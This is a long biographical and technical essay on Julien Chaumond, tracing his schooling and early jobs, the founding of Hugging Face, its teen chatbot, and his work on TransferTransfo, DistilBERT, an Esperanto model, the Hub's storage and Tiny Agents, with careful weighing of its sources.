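# Julien Chaumond: from French engineering schools to co-founder and CTO of Hugging Face

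## Education and work before Hugging Face, 2003 to 2016

Julien Chaumond is a French engineer and the chief technology officer (CTO) of Hugging Face, a New York company he founded in 2016 with Clément Delangue, now its chief executive, and Thomas Wolf, its chief science officer. The company's first product was a chatbot app for teenagers. Today it runs the Hub, the main website for sharing artificial intelligence models, where users publish and download models, datasets and applications. It also maintains Transformers, a software library for loading, running and training models.

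Software is open source when its developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. This definition is harder to apply to AI models, because code is only a small part of what makes them work. A model consists mostly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a program adjusts during training until the model's output fits the training data. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable program can run the model on their own machine or train it further for their own purposes, but the program alone isn't enough. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer may still keep the training data and training code private, in which case outsiders can run and adapt the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Many models loosely called open source are only open-weight.

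Most of the dates for Chaumond's life before 2016 come from his own CV, as copied by two data companies. Stackforce's *Julien Chaumond* keeps much of the original wording, including a first-person line about his research job. *Who is the CTO of Hugging Face in 2026?* (2026), from the sales-data firm Clay, lists his posts with some paragraphs of prose around them. The two agree on most dates, but both seem to derive from the same CV, so their agreement does little to confirm those dates.

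Both companies also added text of their own, which deserves very little trust. Chaumond calls himself "Founder or team member on several Machine-learning based startups". Stackforce changed this to "Co-founder of multiple machine learning startups" in its summary, which is a bigger claim, and the difference matters for at least one of his jobs. In an April 2026 article, Clay credits him with approximately eight years at a company he co-founded in 2016, about ten years earlier. The dated entries deserve a fair amount of trust, if only because former colleagues can read a public CV and object.

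### École Polytechnique and the state's engineers

Chaumond studied applied mathematics at École Polytechnique from 2003 to 2006. Sifted's *Inside the French founders factory churning out AI startups* (2025) supports his attendance independently of the CV, listing both him and Wolf among the school's former students.

Polytechnique, or "l'X", dates from 1794 and is one of the grandes écoles, selective schools separate from France's public universities. Public universities are open to anyone with an adequate school-leaving certificate, but candidates for a grande école have to rank high enough in a national competitive examination. They usually prepare for it in two years of special classes, with 29 to 45 hours of teaching a week. About 500 students a year get into Polytechnique's engineering programme. The programme now lasts four years, and students usually spend the last at another institution,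 in France or abroad. It leads to the *diplôme d'ingénieur*, an engineering diploma at master's level. French students have military status and do military training. The teaching relies heavily on mathematics, both pure and applied.

Chaumond was also a teaching assistant from September 2004 to March 2005 at Lycée Hoche, a school in Versailles that runs preparatory classes. Only Clay's copy lists the job, and Clay's prose wrongly describes it as the start of his academic career.

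Few students at Polytechnique thought about start-ups in those years. Paul Midy, a member of parliament who finished there in 2007, told Sifted that people would have laughed at anyone who proposed one. A more traditional ambition was to join one of the state's technical corps, bodies of career civil servants that recruit from Polytechnique's top graduates. New members train at a specialist school and then take posts in ministries and public agencies. The telecommunications corps used ENST, now Télécom Paris. Philippe Picard calls it the corps's *école d'application*, or training school, in the title of a 2019 article for the Télécom Paris Alumni magazine.

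Olivier Corolleur's career is one example of where this path can lead. He graduated from Polytechnique and Télécom Paris and was at the industry ministry in 2003, according to Next's *Arcep : Olivier Corolleur va devenir directeur « Fibre, infrastructures et territoires »* (2021). In 2007 he moved to the prime minister's services to head an office for communication networks, and in 2010 he joined Arcep, the telecoms regulator.

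Chaumond seems to have started on the same path. Clay lists a Télécom Paris diploma in computer science under the single year 2006, but Stackforce's copy doesn't include it. The diploma is plausible, since a Polytechnique graduate entering the telecommunications corps would be expected to earn one. However, his studies can't all have fitted into 2006, when he already had other commitments.

### Infosys, Stanford and the Trio database

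From April to August 2006, Chaumond was an intern in Bengaluru at Infosys, a large Indian IT services company. His CV does not describe the work.

He then took a master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at Stanford University. A start in autumn 2006, after his internship in Bengaluru, fits the other evidence. Stackforce dates the degree from January 2006 to January 2007, which would overlap with the internship, but the month is almost certainly a placeholder, since every degree on that page begins and ends in January and Clay gives only the years.

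From March 2007 to May 2008 he was a research assistant at Stanford on Trio, an experimental database system. By his own account, his supervisors were Martin Theobald and Jennifer Widom, the professor who led the project.

Ordinary databases have no good way to store an uncertain fact. In *Trio* (2005), Widom proposed a system that would store each piece of data with its accuracy and its origin, which database researchers call lineage. Widom's lecture slides, also titled *Trio*, give the example of student 123, who is majoring in either economics or computer science, but nobody is sure which. Two ordinary rows in a table of majors would mean that the student has both majors, and a blank would lose the information that it is one of these two. Trio stores a single row with two alternatives, (123, Econ ∥ CS), of which only one can be true.

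Trio also records lineage, which is where data came from. If the row comes from a form on which someone ticked two boxes, Trio can keep a link from the row to the form. Such links become more useful once people query the data. Suppose a second table lists each department's building, with economics in the north building and computer science in the south. A query for the student's building then returns "north or south", and the system records that "north" depends on the economics alternative and "south" on the computer science one. A query for the student's degree might return "BA or BSc" in the same way. Without lineage, the two answers would allow four combinations. Lineage reduces these to two, because "north" and "BA" both depend on economics and so must be true or false together. If the registrar later confirms computer science, the answers become "south" and "BSc".

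Widom noted in the slides that researchers had proposed uncertain databases more than twenty years earlier, but most of the early work was theoretical and few people had built anything. Trio was meant to be a working system. Orenstein (2006), in *New system accounts for uncertainty of data and sourcing*, described the Stanford prototype as the first with both uncertainty and lineage built in, and suggested uses from tracking wildlife to comparison shopping. Mutsuzaki, Theobald and colleagues explained in *Trio-One* that they had built the system as a layer on top of a conventional database. The layer translated Trio's data and queries into forms that the ordinary software could handle, and a few stored procedures (small programs kept inside the database) handled the rest.

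*Trio-One* lists nine authors, and Chaumond isn't among them. His absence proves little, because they presented the paper in January 2007 and, by his own dates, he joined the project in March. The paper does confirm one detail of his account, that Widom and Theobald were working on Trio together. His CV doesn't specify which part of the system he worked on.

### The telecommunications corps, 2009 to 2012

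Both copies of the CV list nothing from June 2008 to August 2009. Clay's copy lists Chaumond as an engineer in the Corps des Télécommunications from September 2009 to December 2012, his longest post before Hugging Face. Stackforce's copy lists nothing between Stanford and 2013.

A corps is a body of civil servants, not a workplace, so the entry gives his status but not his job. He could have spent those three years in a ministry, at the regulator or elsewhere in the administration. The corps's name is also a little out of date for the period, because in 2009 the state merged the telecommunications corps into the older corps of mining engineers, the Corps des mines, whose members come under the economy minister. (This would explain why Corolleur, who trained in telecoms, has the title of *ingénieur général des mines*.) An engineer who had trained for the old corps might well keep using its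 name, so the discrepancy is no reason to doubt the entry. Still, one line in a sales-data firm's copy is weak evidence for more than three years of a career.

### Glose, 2013 to 2015

According to his CV, Chaumond was next co-founder and CTO of Glose, in New York, from January 2013 to January 2015. This is the entry that other accounts contradict.

Glose made an e-book app that let readers share their notes on a book and follow what their friends were reading. The standard e-book format, ePub, didn't support the features the team wanted, so they had to develop their own format, and the first version of the app came out only in late 2014. Medium, the online publishing platform, bought the company in January 2021.

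O'Brien (2021) based *How Glose got taken over by the Medium monster* on an interview with Glose's chief executive, Nicolas Princen, a former digital adviser to President Nicolas Sarkozy. The article names Princen, Thomas Ricouard and Arthur Darcet as the three founders and doesn't mention Chaumond. *The makers behind Glose*, a page on Product Hunt, where companies announce new products, credits the same three people with the launches of April and May 2015.

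The Product Hunt page is weaker evidence than it looks. By his own dates, Chaumond had left before both of those launches. The only launch during his time there, in November 2014, lists only Princen, so it omits Ricouard and Darcet as well as Chaumond. The job titles also don't date from 2015, since Ricouard is listed as an engineer at Medium, which did not buy Glose until 2021.

O'Brien's article is harder to set aside, even though a founder who left early can easily drop out of a story that the chief executive tells six years later, when the company is sold. O'Brien describes Ricouard and Darcet working on the product in a living room at the start, while Princen was in New York courting publishers. One would expect a CTO to lead the product work, but in this account two other people are doing it.

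Chaumond probably worked with e-books at some point, judging by one program on GitHub. *epub*, a small open-source program for reading e-book files, is in the account of a user called julien-c, which is also the user name on his Hugging Face profile page, *Julien Chaumond*. The program's description is undated, though, and doesn't mention Glose.

Sources also disagree on the year Glose was founded. O'Brien gives 2013, while *Medium Acquires Digital Reading Platform Glose*, in Publishers Weekly, gives 2014, a year after Chaumond's start date. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that he was there early on, under a title the company later stopped mentioning. A registration document or press report from 2013 or 2014 could settle the question. Without one, "co-founder of Glose" is Chaumond's own description, and Princen's account of the company does not include it.

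### Stupeflix and the ministry, 2015 to 2016

Chaumond spent 2015 in Paris as a software engineer at Stupeflix, a video software company. The title was a step down from CTO, and the CV has no detail on what he built there.

In January 2016 he became an adviser to what the CV calls the "Deputy Minister for Digital Affairs" at the economy ministry. Neither copy gives the minister's name, but it was almost certainly Axelle Lemaire, who had been minister of state for digital affairs since April 2014, according to Open Government Partnership's *Axelle Lemaire*. Lemaire's main project was the Digital Republic bill, the first that a French government had opened to online public consultation before it went to parliament. More than 20,000 people took part and cast over 150,000 votes.

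The Digital Republic bill was going through parliament during Chaumond's months at the ministry. It became law in October 2016, after he had left. The final text, Assemblée nationale et Sénat's *LOI no 2016-1321 du 7 octobre 2016 pour une République numérique* (2016), begins with a section on opening up access to public data. There is no evidence that Chaumond worked on the bill, so any link to his later career in open AI is speculative. As an adviser in a minister's office, he could have been working on other matters.

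Outside the CV, there is some support for the post in *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, a profile published by Sequoia Capital, a Hugging Face investor. It describes Chaumond as a computer engineer who was working in France's economic ministry when he and Delangue joined forces in 2016. The profile matches the CV on the ministry and the year, but it probably relies on the founders' own memories. That makes it weaker evidence than an entry in the *Journal officiel*, the gazette where the French state normally announces the appointment of ministers' advisers. Stackforce dates both his departure from the post and the start of Hugging Face to July 2016, while Clay dates both to August.

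## From a chatbot for teenagers to a software library, 2016 to 2019

### How the founders met

Chaumond was looking for a business partner long before Hugging Face. In 2013 he wrote a blog post called "The Quest for the Ideal CEO-type Co-Founder". He had spent 15 months meeting more than 30 potential chief executives, mainly in Paris and London, and wanted one who could sell, valued technical work and could get excited about the same idea. The search may well have led to Princen first, since by his own CV Chaumond became CTO of Glose in January 2013, with Princen as chief executive. Turing Post, an AI newsletter that later rediscovered the blog post, presents Delangue as the partner he eventually found.

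Delangue came from the commercial side. He had worked at Moodstocks, a Paris company whose app recognised objects through a phone's camera, and then in product and marketing at several start-ups. According to Sequoia Capital, he and Chaumond had been friends for years when they signed up for an online Stanford course and gathered a study group of about three dozen people. Turing Post identifies the course as CS224d, on deep learning for language, and quotes its teacher, Richard Socher, who remembered Delangue's group taking it from New York in 2015. Sequoia's profile seems to place it in 2016. If Socher is right about the year, Chaumond probably followed the course from Paris, where he worked at Stupeflix throughout 2015, according to his CV.

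Wolf was in the study group, and by the end of the course the other two had invited him to work with them. He had a doctorate in statistical and quantum physics and a law degree, and had advised companies on their patents, according to his speaker page for the AI Engineer conference. Accounts differ on how he knew Chaumond. According to Sequoia's profile, they played in a band together, while Turing Post traces the friendship to École Polytechnique. Osman, Sewell and Balasinorwala mention the band in their company profile for Contrary Research, *Hugging Face*, but also report that Chaumond called Wolf an old friend from engineering school. The accounts can both be true, but the school connection has better support because it comes from Chaumond himself and both men attended Polytechnique.

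In an undated DagsHub interview, *Large models in production with 🤗 HuggingFace CTO Julien Chaumond*, Chaumond said the founders were excited about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They "basically wanted an excuse to leave our previous companies" and work on it full-time, though his own last employer was a ministry. He and Delangue picked the name. They wanted an emoji, and liked that the hugging face is clearly not human but has hands and makes a human gesture.

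The job titles match the little evidence there is about who did what. Delangue spoke for the company, and an unnamed person there, quoted by Turing Post, described Wolf as the one training the models. Chaumond was responsible for the engineering, but press coverage from 2017 and 2018 mostly quotes Delangue and doesn't identify which parts of the app Chaumond built.

### An app with no useful purpose

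The chatbot reached Apple's App Store in March 2017, after six months of private testing. Delangue explained in VentureBeat's *Hugging Face launches app to be your AI friend* that the bot was meant only to be fun, rather like a pet or a Tamagotchi, the electronic toy that children had to feed and look after. It would not sell things, manage calendars or control devices. It sent jokes, animated pictures and selfies, and the more messages a user wrote, the more it sent back. Most users were between 13 and 20. During the tests the team had tried to make the bot's answers more accurate, but gave up when this had no effect on the share of users who kept coming back.

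In his Product Hunt launch post, *Hugging Face*, Delangue reported a few thousand teenage testers and more than a million messages. He wrote that over 30% of users had expressed some emotional connection to their AI friend. He also told VentureBeat's reporter that the bot drew 50 interactions a day, presumably per user. That can't have been typical, because a million messages in six months is about 5,500 a day, which 110 people could produce at that rate. Most of the few thousand testers must have written far less or left early. Sequoia's profile gives an eventual total of more than a billion messages across mobile, web and social networks, a figure that presumably comes from the company.

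The chatbot used several separate models. NVIDIA's *Cheeky AI Chatbot Wants to be your BFF* lists models for sentiment, emotion, sarcasm and image recognition. These could help sort an incoming message, but the chatbot also needed a way to produce replies. Chatbots of the period relied heavily on scripts, picking a prewritten sentence and filling its gaps with words from the user's message.

Users could see signs of the app's programming. When the reporter Justin Caffier introduced himself to it in Vice's *I Tried to Turn an AI Bot Into My BFF*, it called him "undefined", which JavaScript prints when a variable has no value. It sent him the same selfie three days in a row. When he told it his mood, it promised to remember that he was feeling "hi I am feeling depressed today", apparently because the program had pasted his whole message into a gap meant for one word. Caffier began to suspect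 that he was talking to a script.

An article written from the company's point of view for the Télécom Paris Alumni magazine argued that an emotional AI could still become the first mainstream use of the technology, much as silly selfie filters had made augmented reality popular. Its publication there slightly supports the Télécom Paris diploma listed on Clay's copy of Chaumond's CV, since neither Delangue nor Wolf seems to have studied at the school.

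The company's first $1.2 million of investment came from SV Angel, the basketball player Kevin Durant and Betaworks, whose Botcamp programme for bot start-ups the company had attended in 2016. It had five employees at the launch. Alworth, in *Could A.I. Replace Pets and Friends*, reported a further $4 million from a round led by Ronny Conway of the investment firm a_capital. Delangue said this would let the company develop its technology for a few years without having to earn money. Turing Post dates the round to May 2018 and connects it with the company's open-source library, but the link to the library looks like hindsight, since Alworth's report is entirely about the chatbot.

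### TransferTransfo

Researchers had been training neural networks on recorded conversations since about 2015, in the hope that the networks would produce suitable replies without scripts. *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) lists three faults in these networks: they had no consistent personality, took in little beyond the last message, and fell back on vague answers such as "I don't know". The paper's four authors were all at Hugging Face: Wolf, the researcher Victor Sanh, Chaumond and Delangue. It doesn't specify what Chaumond contributed.

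To address this, they used transfer learning. They started with a pretrained model, which had already been trained on a large body of general text, rather than training a network on conversations alone. They then trained it further on a smaller set of dialogues, a step called fine-tuning.

The model was a transformer, a neural-network design from 2017 that underlies most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers (768 in this model). The lists then pass through a series of layers (12 in this model). In each layer, a step called attention calculates how relevant other tokens are to a given token and mixes their numbers into its own in those proportions. In "the cat left its food because it was ill", a large share of the numbers mixed into "it" would come from "cat". Older networks processed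 a sentence one word at a time, and information from the early words tended to fade. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) and makes it practical to train on very large amounts of text.

The model uses the last layer's numbers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. In this version of the design, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, because otherwise the model would have access to the token it has to predict.

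Training such a model was expensive, but OpenAI had already trained one, now known as GPT-1, on more than 7,000 unpublished books (about 800 million words) and released the weights. Hugging Face had converted the model to another software framework, and Wolf and colleagues started from that version.

For the fine-tuning, they used PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of conversations between pairs of paid online workers. Each worker received a persona of a few sentences and had to get to know the other. If one persona includes "I am an artist" and "I have four children", and the other person asks how old the children are, the program joins the persona sentences, the last three to five messages and a candidate reply into one long sequence.

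Each token enters the model as the sum of three lists of numbers. The first represents the word and the second its position, and the model learned both in pretraining. The third marks whether the token belongs to the persona, the first speaker's messages or the second's. The model learns this one during fine-tuning, because the books it was pretrained on have no such labels. The persona sentences all share the same position numbers, since the order of facts about a person shouldn't affect the reply.

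The model then trains on two tasks together. One is to predict the real reply word by word. The other is to pick the real reply out of a line-up with two to six random ones from elsewhere in the data, where a line about someone's dog, say, might compete with the children's ages. For this task the program puts a special marker at the end of each candidate and converts the last layer's numbers for that marker into a score. Training adjusts the weights to push the real reply's score above the others. The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

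loss = 2 × (word-prediction loss) + (reply-choice loss)

so word prediction counts double. The fine-tuning took about ten hours on four GPUs.

To write its own reply, the system builds several candidate sentences in parallel and blocks those that copy the persona. It then ranks the finished candidates by their probability and their score on the reply-choice task. Giving that score more weight kept replies closer to the persona but made them less varied.

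### First on the metrics, second with people

The team entered the model in ConvAI2, a chatbot contest at the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues report in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) that Hugging Face came first among 23 entrants on all three automatic measures, which the organisers calculated on conversations the teams had never seen.

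The first measure was perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about each word of the real reply. For a reply of *m* words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*m*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ*))

where *p*(*wᵢ*) is the probability the model gave to word *i*. Hugging Face scored 16.28, about as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely words, and the organisers' best baseline model scored 29.8. On Hits@1, the share of cases in which a model picks the real reply out of 20, Hugging Face scored 80.7% against 55.2% for the best baseline. On F1, which measures how many words the model's reply shares with the real one, it scored 19.5 against 16.18. Wolf and colleagues call these "absolute" improvements of 45%, 46% and 20%, but the percentages are relative. The absolute gain on Hits@1 was 25.5 percentage points.

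F1 was nearly useless as a measure of conversation. The organisers found that a bot that always replied "i am you to do and your is like" would score 19.6, higher than every entrant.

The grand prize depended on human judges, who chatted briefly with each of the six finalists and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4. Hugging Face came second with 2.68, behind Lost in Conversation with 3.11. Real people scored 3.48. Dinan and colleagues weren't sure why the order had changed, so they reread a sample of the conversations without knowing which bot was which. They noticed that Hugging Face's bot asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it opened a reply with a question word 107 times, against 12 for humans. None of the three automatic measures could detect this, because each was calculated one reply at a time.

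Sources disagree about the text used to pretrain the entry. According to the organisers' summary, it was the Billion Word corpus, a collection of shuffled sentences, but Wolf and colleagues explain that they chose whole books because shuffled sentences don't teach a model to follow a long text. The scores in the two papers are identical, so they probably describe the same system, and its makers are the more reliable source. The winning team had also built on GPT-1. Dinan and colleagues concluded that pretrained transformers were the best models available for the task.

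That result was awkward for a company selling a chatbot, since anyone could download the same weights. But the software for adapting pretrained models had many uses besides chat. Someone at the company, again unnamed in Turing Post, said the tools the team needed for conversation could apply to all NLP tasks.

### BERT in PyTorch

Hugging Face had published some of its code from the beginning. Chaumond told DagsHub's interviewer that one of its first open-source libraries handled coreference, the task of working out which person or thing a pronoun refers to. The team had built it on spaCy, a popular NLP library, and it had "some success".

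Google released BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) in October 2018. "Bidirectional" means that BERT uses the words on both sides of a given point, whereas GPT-1 uses only those before it. Google's researchers trained BERT largely by hiding words in a text and having the model fill them in. A model trained this way is poorly suited to writing but very good at tasks where the whole text is already there, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative or finding the answer to a question in a passage. A company could fine-tune BERT with far fewer labelled examples than it would need to train a model from scratch.

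However, Google had written BERT for its own framework, TensorFlow. A framework is a library that provides the building blocks of neural networks, runs their arithmetic on GPUs and works out how to adjust each weight during training. In TensorFlow at the time, programmers normally had to describe a whole computation before running any of it. PyTorch, Facebook's framework, ran each line immediately, like ordinary Python code, which made experiments easier to write and debug. Many researchers preferred PyTorch, but they couldn't load Google's files into it directly. Someone had to rewrite each layer in PyTorch, copy over the weights and check that both versions gave the same output for the same input.

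Hugging Face published a working version within about a week. Chaumond gives the main credit to Wolf, who he says hardly slept while working on it with a few colleagues. He doesn't name the colleagues or claim to have been one of them. Over the next few weeks, he says, the founders realised how many people had wanted a clean PyTorch version of BERT. He calls this the starting point for doing more and more of their work in the open.

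Wolf, however, named GPT-1 as the reason they switched from being "a game company" to an open-source platform, in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Building the “App Store” for Robots*. *TransferTransfo* gives his account some support. Entries for ConvAI2's automatic round closed on 30 September 2018, so if the paper describes the contest entry correctly, Hugging Face had converted GPT-1 before BERT came out. Perhaps the simplest reading is that GPT-1 got the team into this kind of work and BERT showed them how large the audience was. Both men were speaking years later, when the company had a well-rehearsed story about its origins.

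The change took months. The *TransferTransfo* paper, which is entirely about chatbots, came out in January 2019, three months after BERT. Osman and colleagues say the company formally changed its business in 2019 and then discontinued the app.

### The $15 million round

Other developers were soon building on the new software, which grew to cover more models and took the name Transformers. In August 2019, less than a year after the BERT conversion, the company behind spaCy released a package that connected its library to Transformers (Explosion, *Year in review 2019*). Hugging Face had once built on spaCy. By November the software also worked with Google's framework TensorFlow, and the team had written a guest post, *Hugging Face* (2019), for the TensorFlow blog. In it they claimed more than a thousand companies as users, including Apple, Microsoft's search engine Bing and the British bank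 Monzo.

In December 2019 Hugging Face raised $15 million. Lux Capital, which led the round, explained its reasons in *Our Investment in Hugging Face*, citing more than a million installs and about 19,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like. Installs can overstate the number of users, since one developer can install a library many times. Lux's statement doesn't mention the chatbot for teenagers. The company still had only 15 employees, according to the news item *Hugging Face Raises $15 million to Expand its Open Source Software*.

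Durant and Betaworks, who had backed the AI friend in 2017, invested again. Other investors included Richard Socher, who had taught the Stanford course, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose model weights the founders had used for their own chatbot.

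## What Chaumond built as CTO

### The Transformers library

The investors of December 2019 were betting on the Transformers library, which gave developers one common way to use models from many research groups. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes its design. Chaumond is fourth of the paper's 22 authors, and was also fourth in an early version with 11. The paper doesn't list each author's contributions, so it links him to the library but doesn't show which code he wrote.

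Every model in the library consists of a tokenizer, a transformer and a head. Suppose a shop wants to sort its reviews into positive and negative. The tokenizer splits each review into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The transformer converts these into lists of numbers that reflect each token's context. The head, a small final layer, turns the lists into an answer, in this case one score for "positive" and one for "negative".

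The tokenizer must match the one used in the model's pretraining. If token 4,000 was "river" in pretraining and the tokenizer now uses that number for "battery", the program will still run, but the model will process "useless battery" in a review as "useless river".

Users can swap the head to suit their task. One kind of head finds an answer in a passage by scoring every token as a possible start or end of the answer. Another labels each token, for example to pick out people's names. Heads can be tiny. The smaller standard version of BERT has 110 million weights and uses 768 numbers per token, so a final layer with two possible answers needs only about 1,500 weights. A new head starts with random weights, so users still have to fine-tune the model on examples of their task.

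Loading a published model takes two lines of code, one for the tokenizer and one for the model. Here they follow a line that stores the name of the model, in this case FlauBERT, a French version of BERT:

```
name = "flaubert/flaubert_base_uncased"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(name)
```

The last line first fetches a small configuration file, which records the model's architecture and dimensions. The library then builds an empty network of that design, downloads the weights and copies them in. It keeps the files on the user's computer so the next run doesn't download them again. To try a different model, the user changes the name in quotation marks. This works only if the library already includes code for that model's architecture.

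Wolf and colleagues describe one user, the dashboard company Plotly, that wanted automatic summaries of documents and did not need to train a model. Its staff, who had no expertise in machine learning, found a summarisation model on the Hub and ran it.

### DistilBERT

BERT was too big and slow for many uses, especially on phones. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut et al., 2019) presented a model with 40% fewer weights that kept most of BERT's accuracy. Chaumond is third of the four authors, which suggests a larger share of the work than fourth place among 22, although neither paper specifies what each author contributed.

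The team used knowledge distillation, an existing technique in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher). In the sentence "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ___", ordinary training counts only the missing word as correct and treats "story" as just as wrong as "carrot". BERT, the teacher, gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to other sensible words, including "story". The student trains on all these probabilities, so it gets far more information from each sentence.

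Many of the probabilities are close to zero, so the team evened them out first. If a model's raw score for word *i* is *zᵢ*, the probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Say the scores are 4 for "day", 3 for "life" and 0 for "story", and there are no other words. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. At *T* = 2 they are 57%, 35% and 8%, and "story" has a noticeable effect on the training. The student then tries to reduce

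distillation loss = −Σ *tᵢ* log *sᵢ*

where *tᵢ* is the teacher's probability for word *i* and *sᵢ* the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Sanh and colleagues added BERT's usual missing-word loss and a third term that pulls the student's internal lists of numbers towards the teacher's.

The student has six layers, half as many as BERT, and starts as a copy of every second BERT layer. These starting weights mattered more than any single part of the loss. Replacing them with random weights lowered the average score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, by 3.69 points. Removing the distillation loss lowered it by 2.96 points, and removing the missing-word loss by only 0.31.

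Training took about 90 hours on eight GPUs. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT from the same year, had needed a day on 1,024 GPUs.

| | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 110 million | 66 million |
| Time to process one test set without a GPU | 668 seconds | 410 seconds |
| Average GLUE score | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Film reviews sorted correctly | 93.46% | 92.82% |
| Question answering (F1) | 88.5 | 85.8 |

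Sanh and colleagues summed this up as 60% faster with 97% of BERT's language understanding. Both figures are fair, but "60% faster" means 39% less time, and the 97% is an average that includes one large loss. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the score dropped from 69.3 to 59.9, and guessing would score about 50.

The team also built a question-answering app for the iPhone 7 Plus. On that phone, DistilBERT ran 71% faster than BERT and took up 207 MB. By 2020, DistilBERT was one of the library's widely downloaded models.

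### A language model for Esperanto

Chaumond's authorship is clearer for Hugging Face's February 2020 tutorial, *How to train a new language model from scratch using Transformers and Tokenizers*. His Hugging Face profile lists it among his articles, and one of its test sentences is "Mi estas Julien", Esperanto for "I am Julien".

He chose Esperanto partly because its grammar is regular. All common nouns end in -o and all adjectives in -a, so even a small model should learn patterns that are easy to see. The 3 GB of training text came partly from the web and partly from sources such as news, literature and Wikipedia.

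The first step was to make a tokenizer. The program starts with single bytes, roughly one per letter, and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Its first merge joined "l" and "a", which spell the Esperanto word for "the". Chaumond stopped it after about five minutes, at 52,000 tokens, a size he called arbitrary. Esperanto text needed about 30% fewer of these tokens than of those used by GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained mainly on English. "Julien" was split into "Juli" and "en", evidently because it wasn't common enough to get its own token.

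The model, EsperBERTo, had six layers and 84 million weights. Nearly half of these were in the vocabulary table, because each of the 52,000 tokens needed its own list of 768 numbers. It trained on the same missing-word task as BERT, going through the text five times.

Chaumond then tested the model on "La suno ___" ("The sun ___"). Its first choice was "brilis" ("shone"), at 25%, and its top five choices were all verbs. He also tried an Esperanto version of the "beginning of a beautiful ___" sentence, and got "vivo" (life), "vespero" (evening), "laboro" (work) and "tago" (day). Finally, he fine-tuned the model to label each word's part of speech, and it worked on his example sentence. The model had clearly learned some grammar, but he gave no score on a standard test, so it's hard to know how good it was.

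### From upload to download

The last step of the tutorial was to share the model. Chaumond published the word-labelling version of *EsperBERTo* on the Hub under his own account, where its page has a box for trying it out. Anyone could then load it by name, as they could with FlauBERT.

Chaumond recalled in Hugging Face's *AMA with Julien Chaumond, HF CTO*, a question-and-answer session with users, that the Hub began as direct uploads to an S3 bucket, essentially a folder on Amazon's storage service. A plain folder is risky for files that other people's software depends on. If a developer replaces a model's weights, every program that loads them may start giving different answers, and nobody can easily tell why.

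In 2020 the company moved to repositories managed with Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code. Someone who publishes a model today creates a repository and adds the configuration file, tokenizer files, weights and a model card. Git gives each change an identifier, which users can put in the loading call to keep getting the same version, whatever the developer uploads later.

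The model card describes the model for other people. Chaumond's tutorial recommended covering the training data and settings, the test results, the intended uses and the limitations. He didn't follow this advice very closely himself. Under "Training Details", EsperBERTo's card lists only a checkpoint number and the name of the machine, galinette, though it refers readers to the tutorial.

The weights need separate storage. Git works well for source code, which consists of small text files, but Hugging Face's *Xet* explains that files on the Hub often run to gigabytes and a few to terabytes. The company therefore used Git LFS (Large File Storage), an extension that puts a short pointer in the repository and keeps the real file elsewhere. The software follows the pointer when someone downloads the model. Some users learned about Git LFS from an error message, including one in the Hugging Face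 forum thread *Model Versioning* who couldn't upload a model because a file was over the 10 MB limit for plain Git.

Git LFS was always meant to be temporary, according to Hugging Face's *xethub joins hf*, posted on Chaumond's account in 2024. The company chose it because it was reasonably well known and would get the Hub started. Its main weakness is that it treats each file as a single block, so someone who corrects one row of a 10 GB dataset has to upload all 10 GB again. In 2024 Hugging Face acquired XetHub, a start-up working on this problem. Chaumond said its team would help the Hub switch to "our own, better version of LFS".

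The new system, Xet, divides each file into chunks and uploads only those it doesn't already have. It cuts wherever certain patterns appear in the data, so the chunks vary in length. With chunks of a fixed length, one extra row at the top of a file would shift every later cut, and all the chunks would look new. When the cuts depend on the content, only the chunks near the extra row change. In the company's own tests, this made transfers of successive versions about twice as fast. The gain should be much smaller for a model after full fine-tuning, which changes almost every weight and leaves few chunks to reuse.

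Hugging Face also announced that it was moving the Hub's repositories to Gitaly, software that can spread Git repositories over several machines. The Hub then had 53,000 models, and Python programs were loading models 30 million times a day. A single failure could have taken the old system down, and the staff wanted to reduce the risk of losing users' work, according to the company's *Switching our git infra to Gitaly*.

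### JavaScript tools and Tiny Agents

Chaumond still writes code. An automatic summary of his public work by Exceeds AI covers November 2024 to March 2026. Its language is inflated, but it names the projects and the months. The main project it lists is huggingface.js, a set of JavaScript libraries that let web developers use the Hub's models and services.

Much of this work in early 2025 concerned Inference Providers. Most users don't have the expensive GPUs needed to run a large model. With this service, they send a request through Hugging Face to an outside company such as Fireworks.ai or Nebius, which runs the model and returns the result. Chaumond worked on the code that sends each request to the right company. His Hugging Face profile also lists several articles announcing the service and its new partners, although he may have written them with others.

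His best-known piece from that year is a blog post, "Tiny Agents: an MCP-powered agent in 50 lines of code". An agent is a program in which a language model can use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connection for each tool.

Chaumond's point, as the Chinese version of the post, *Tiny Agents*, has it, was that once a program can connect to MCP tools, an agent is little more than a loop. One of his examples was a request to write a haiku about the Hugging Face community and save it to a file on the desktop. It works roughly like this:

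1. The program collects a list of available tools, each with a description, and sends it to the language model with the user's request.
2. The model writes the haiku and asks for the file-writing tool, giving the file name and the text.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. It sends the whole conversation back to the model, which can ask for another tool or reply that the task is finished.

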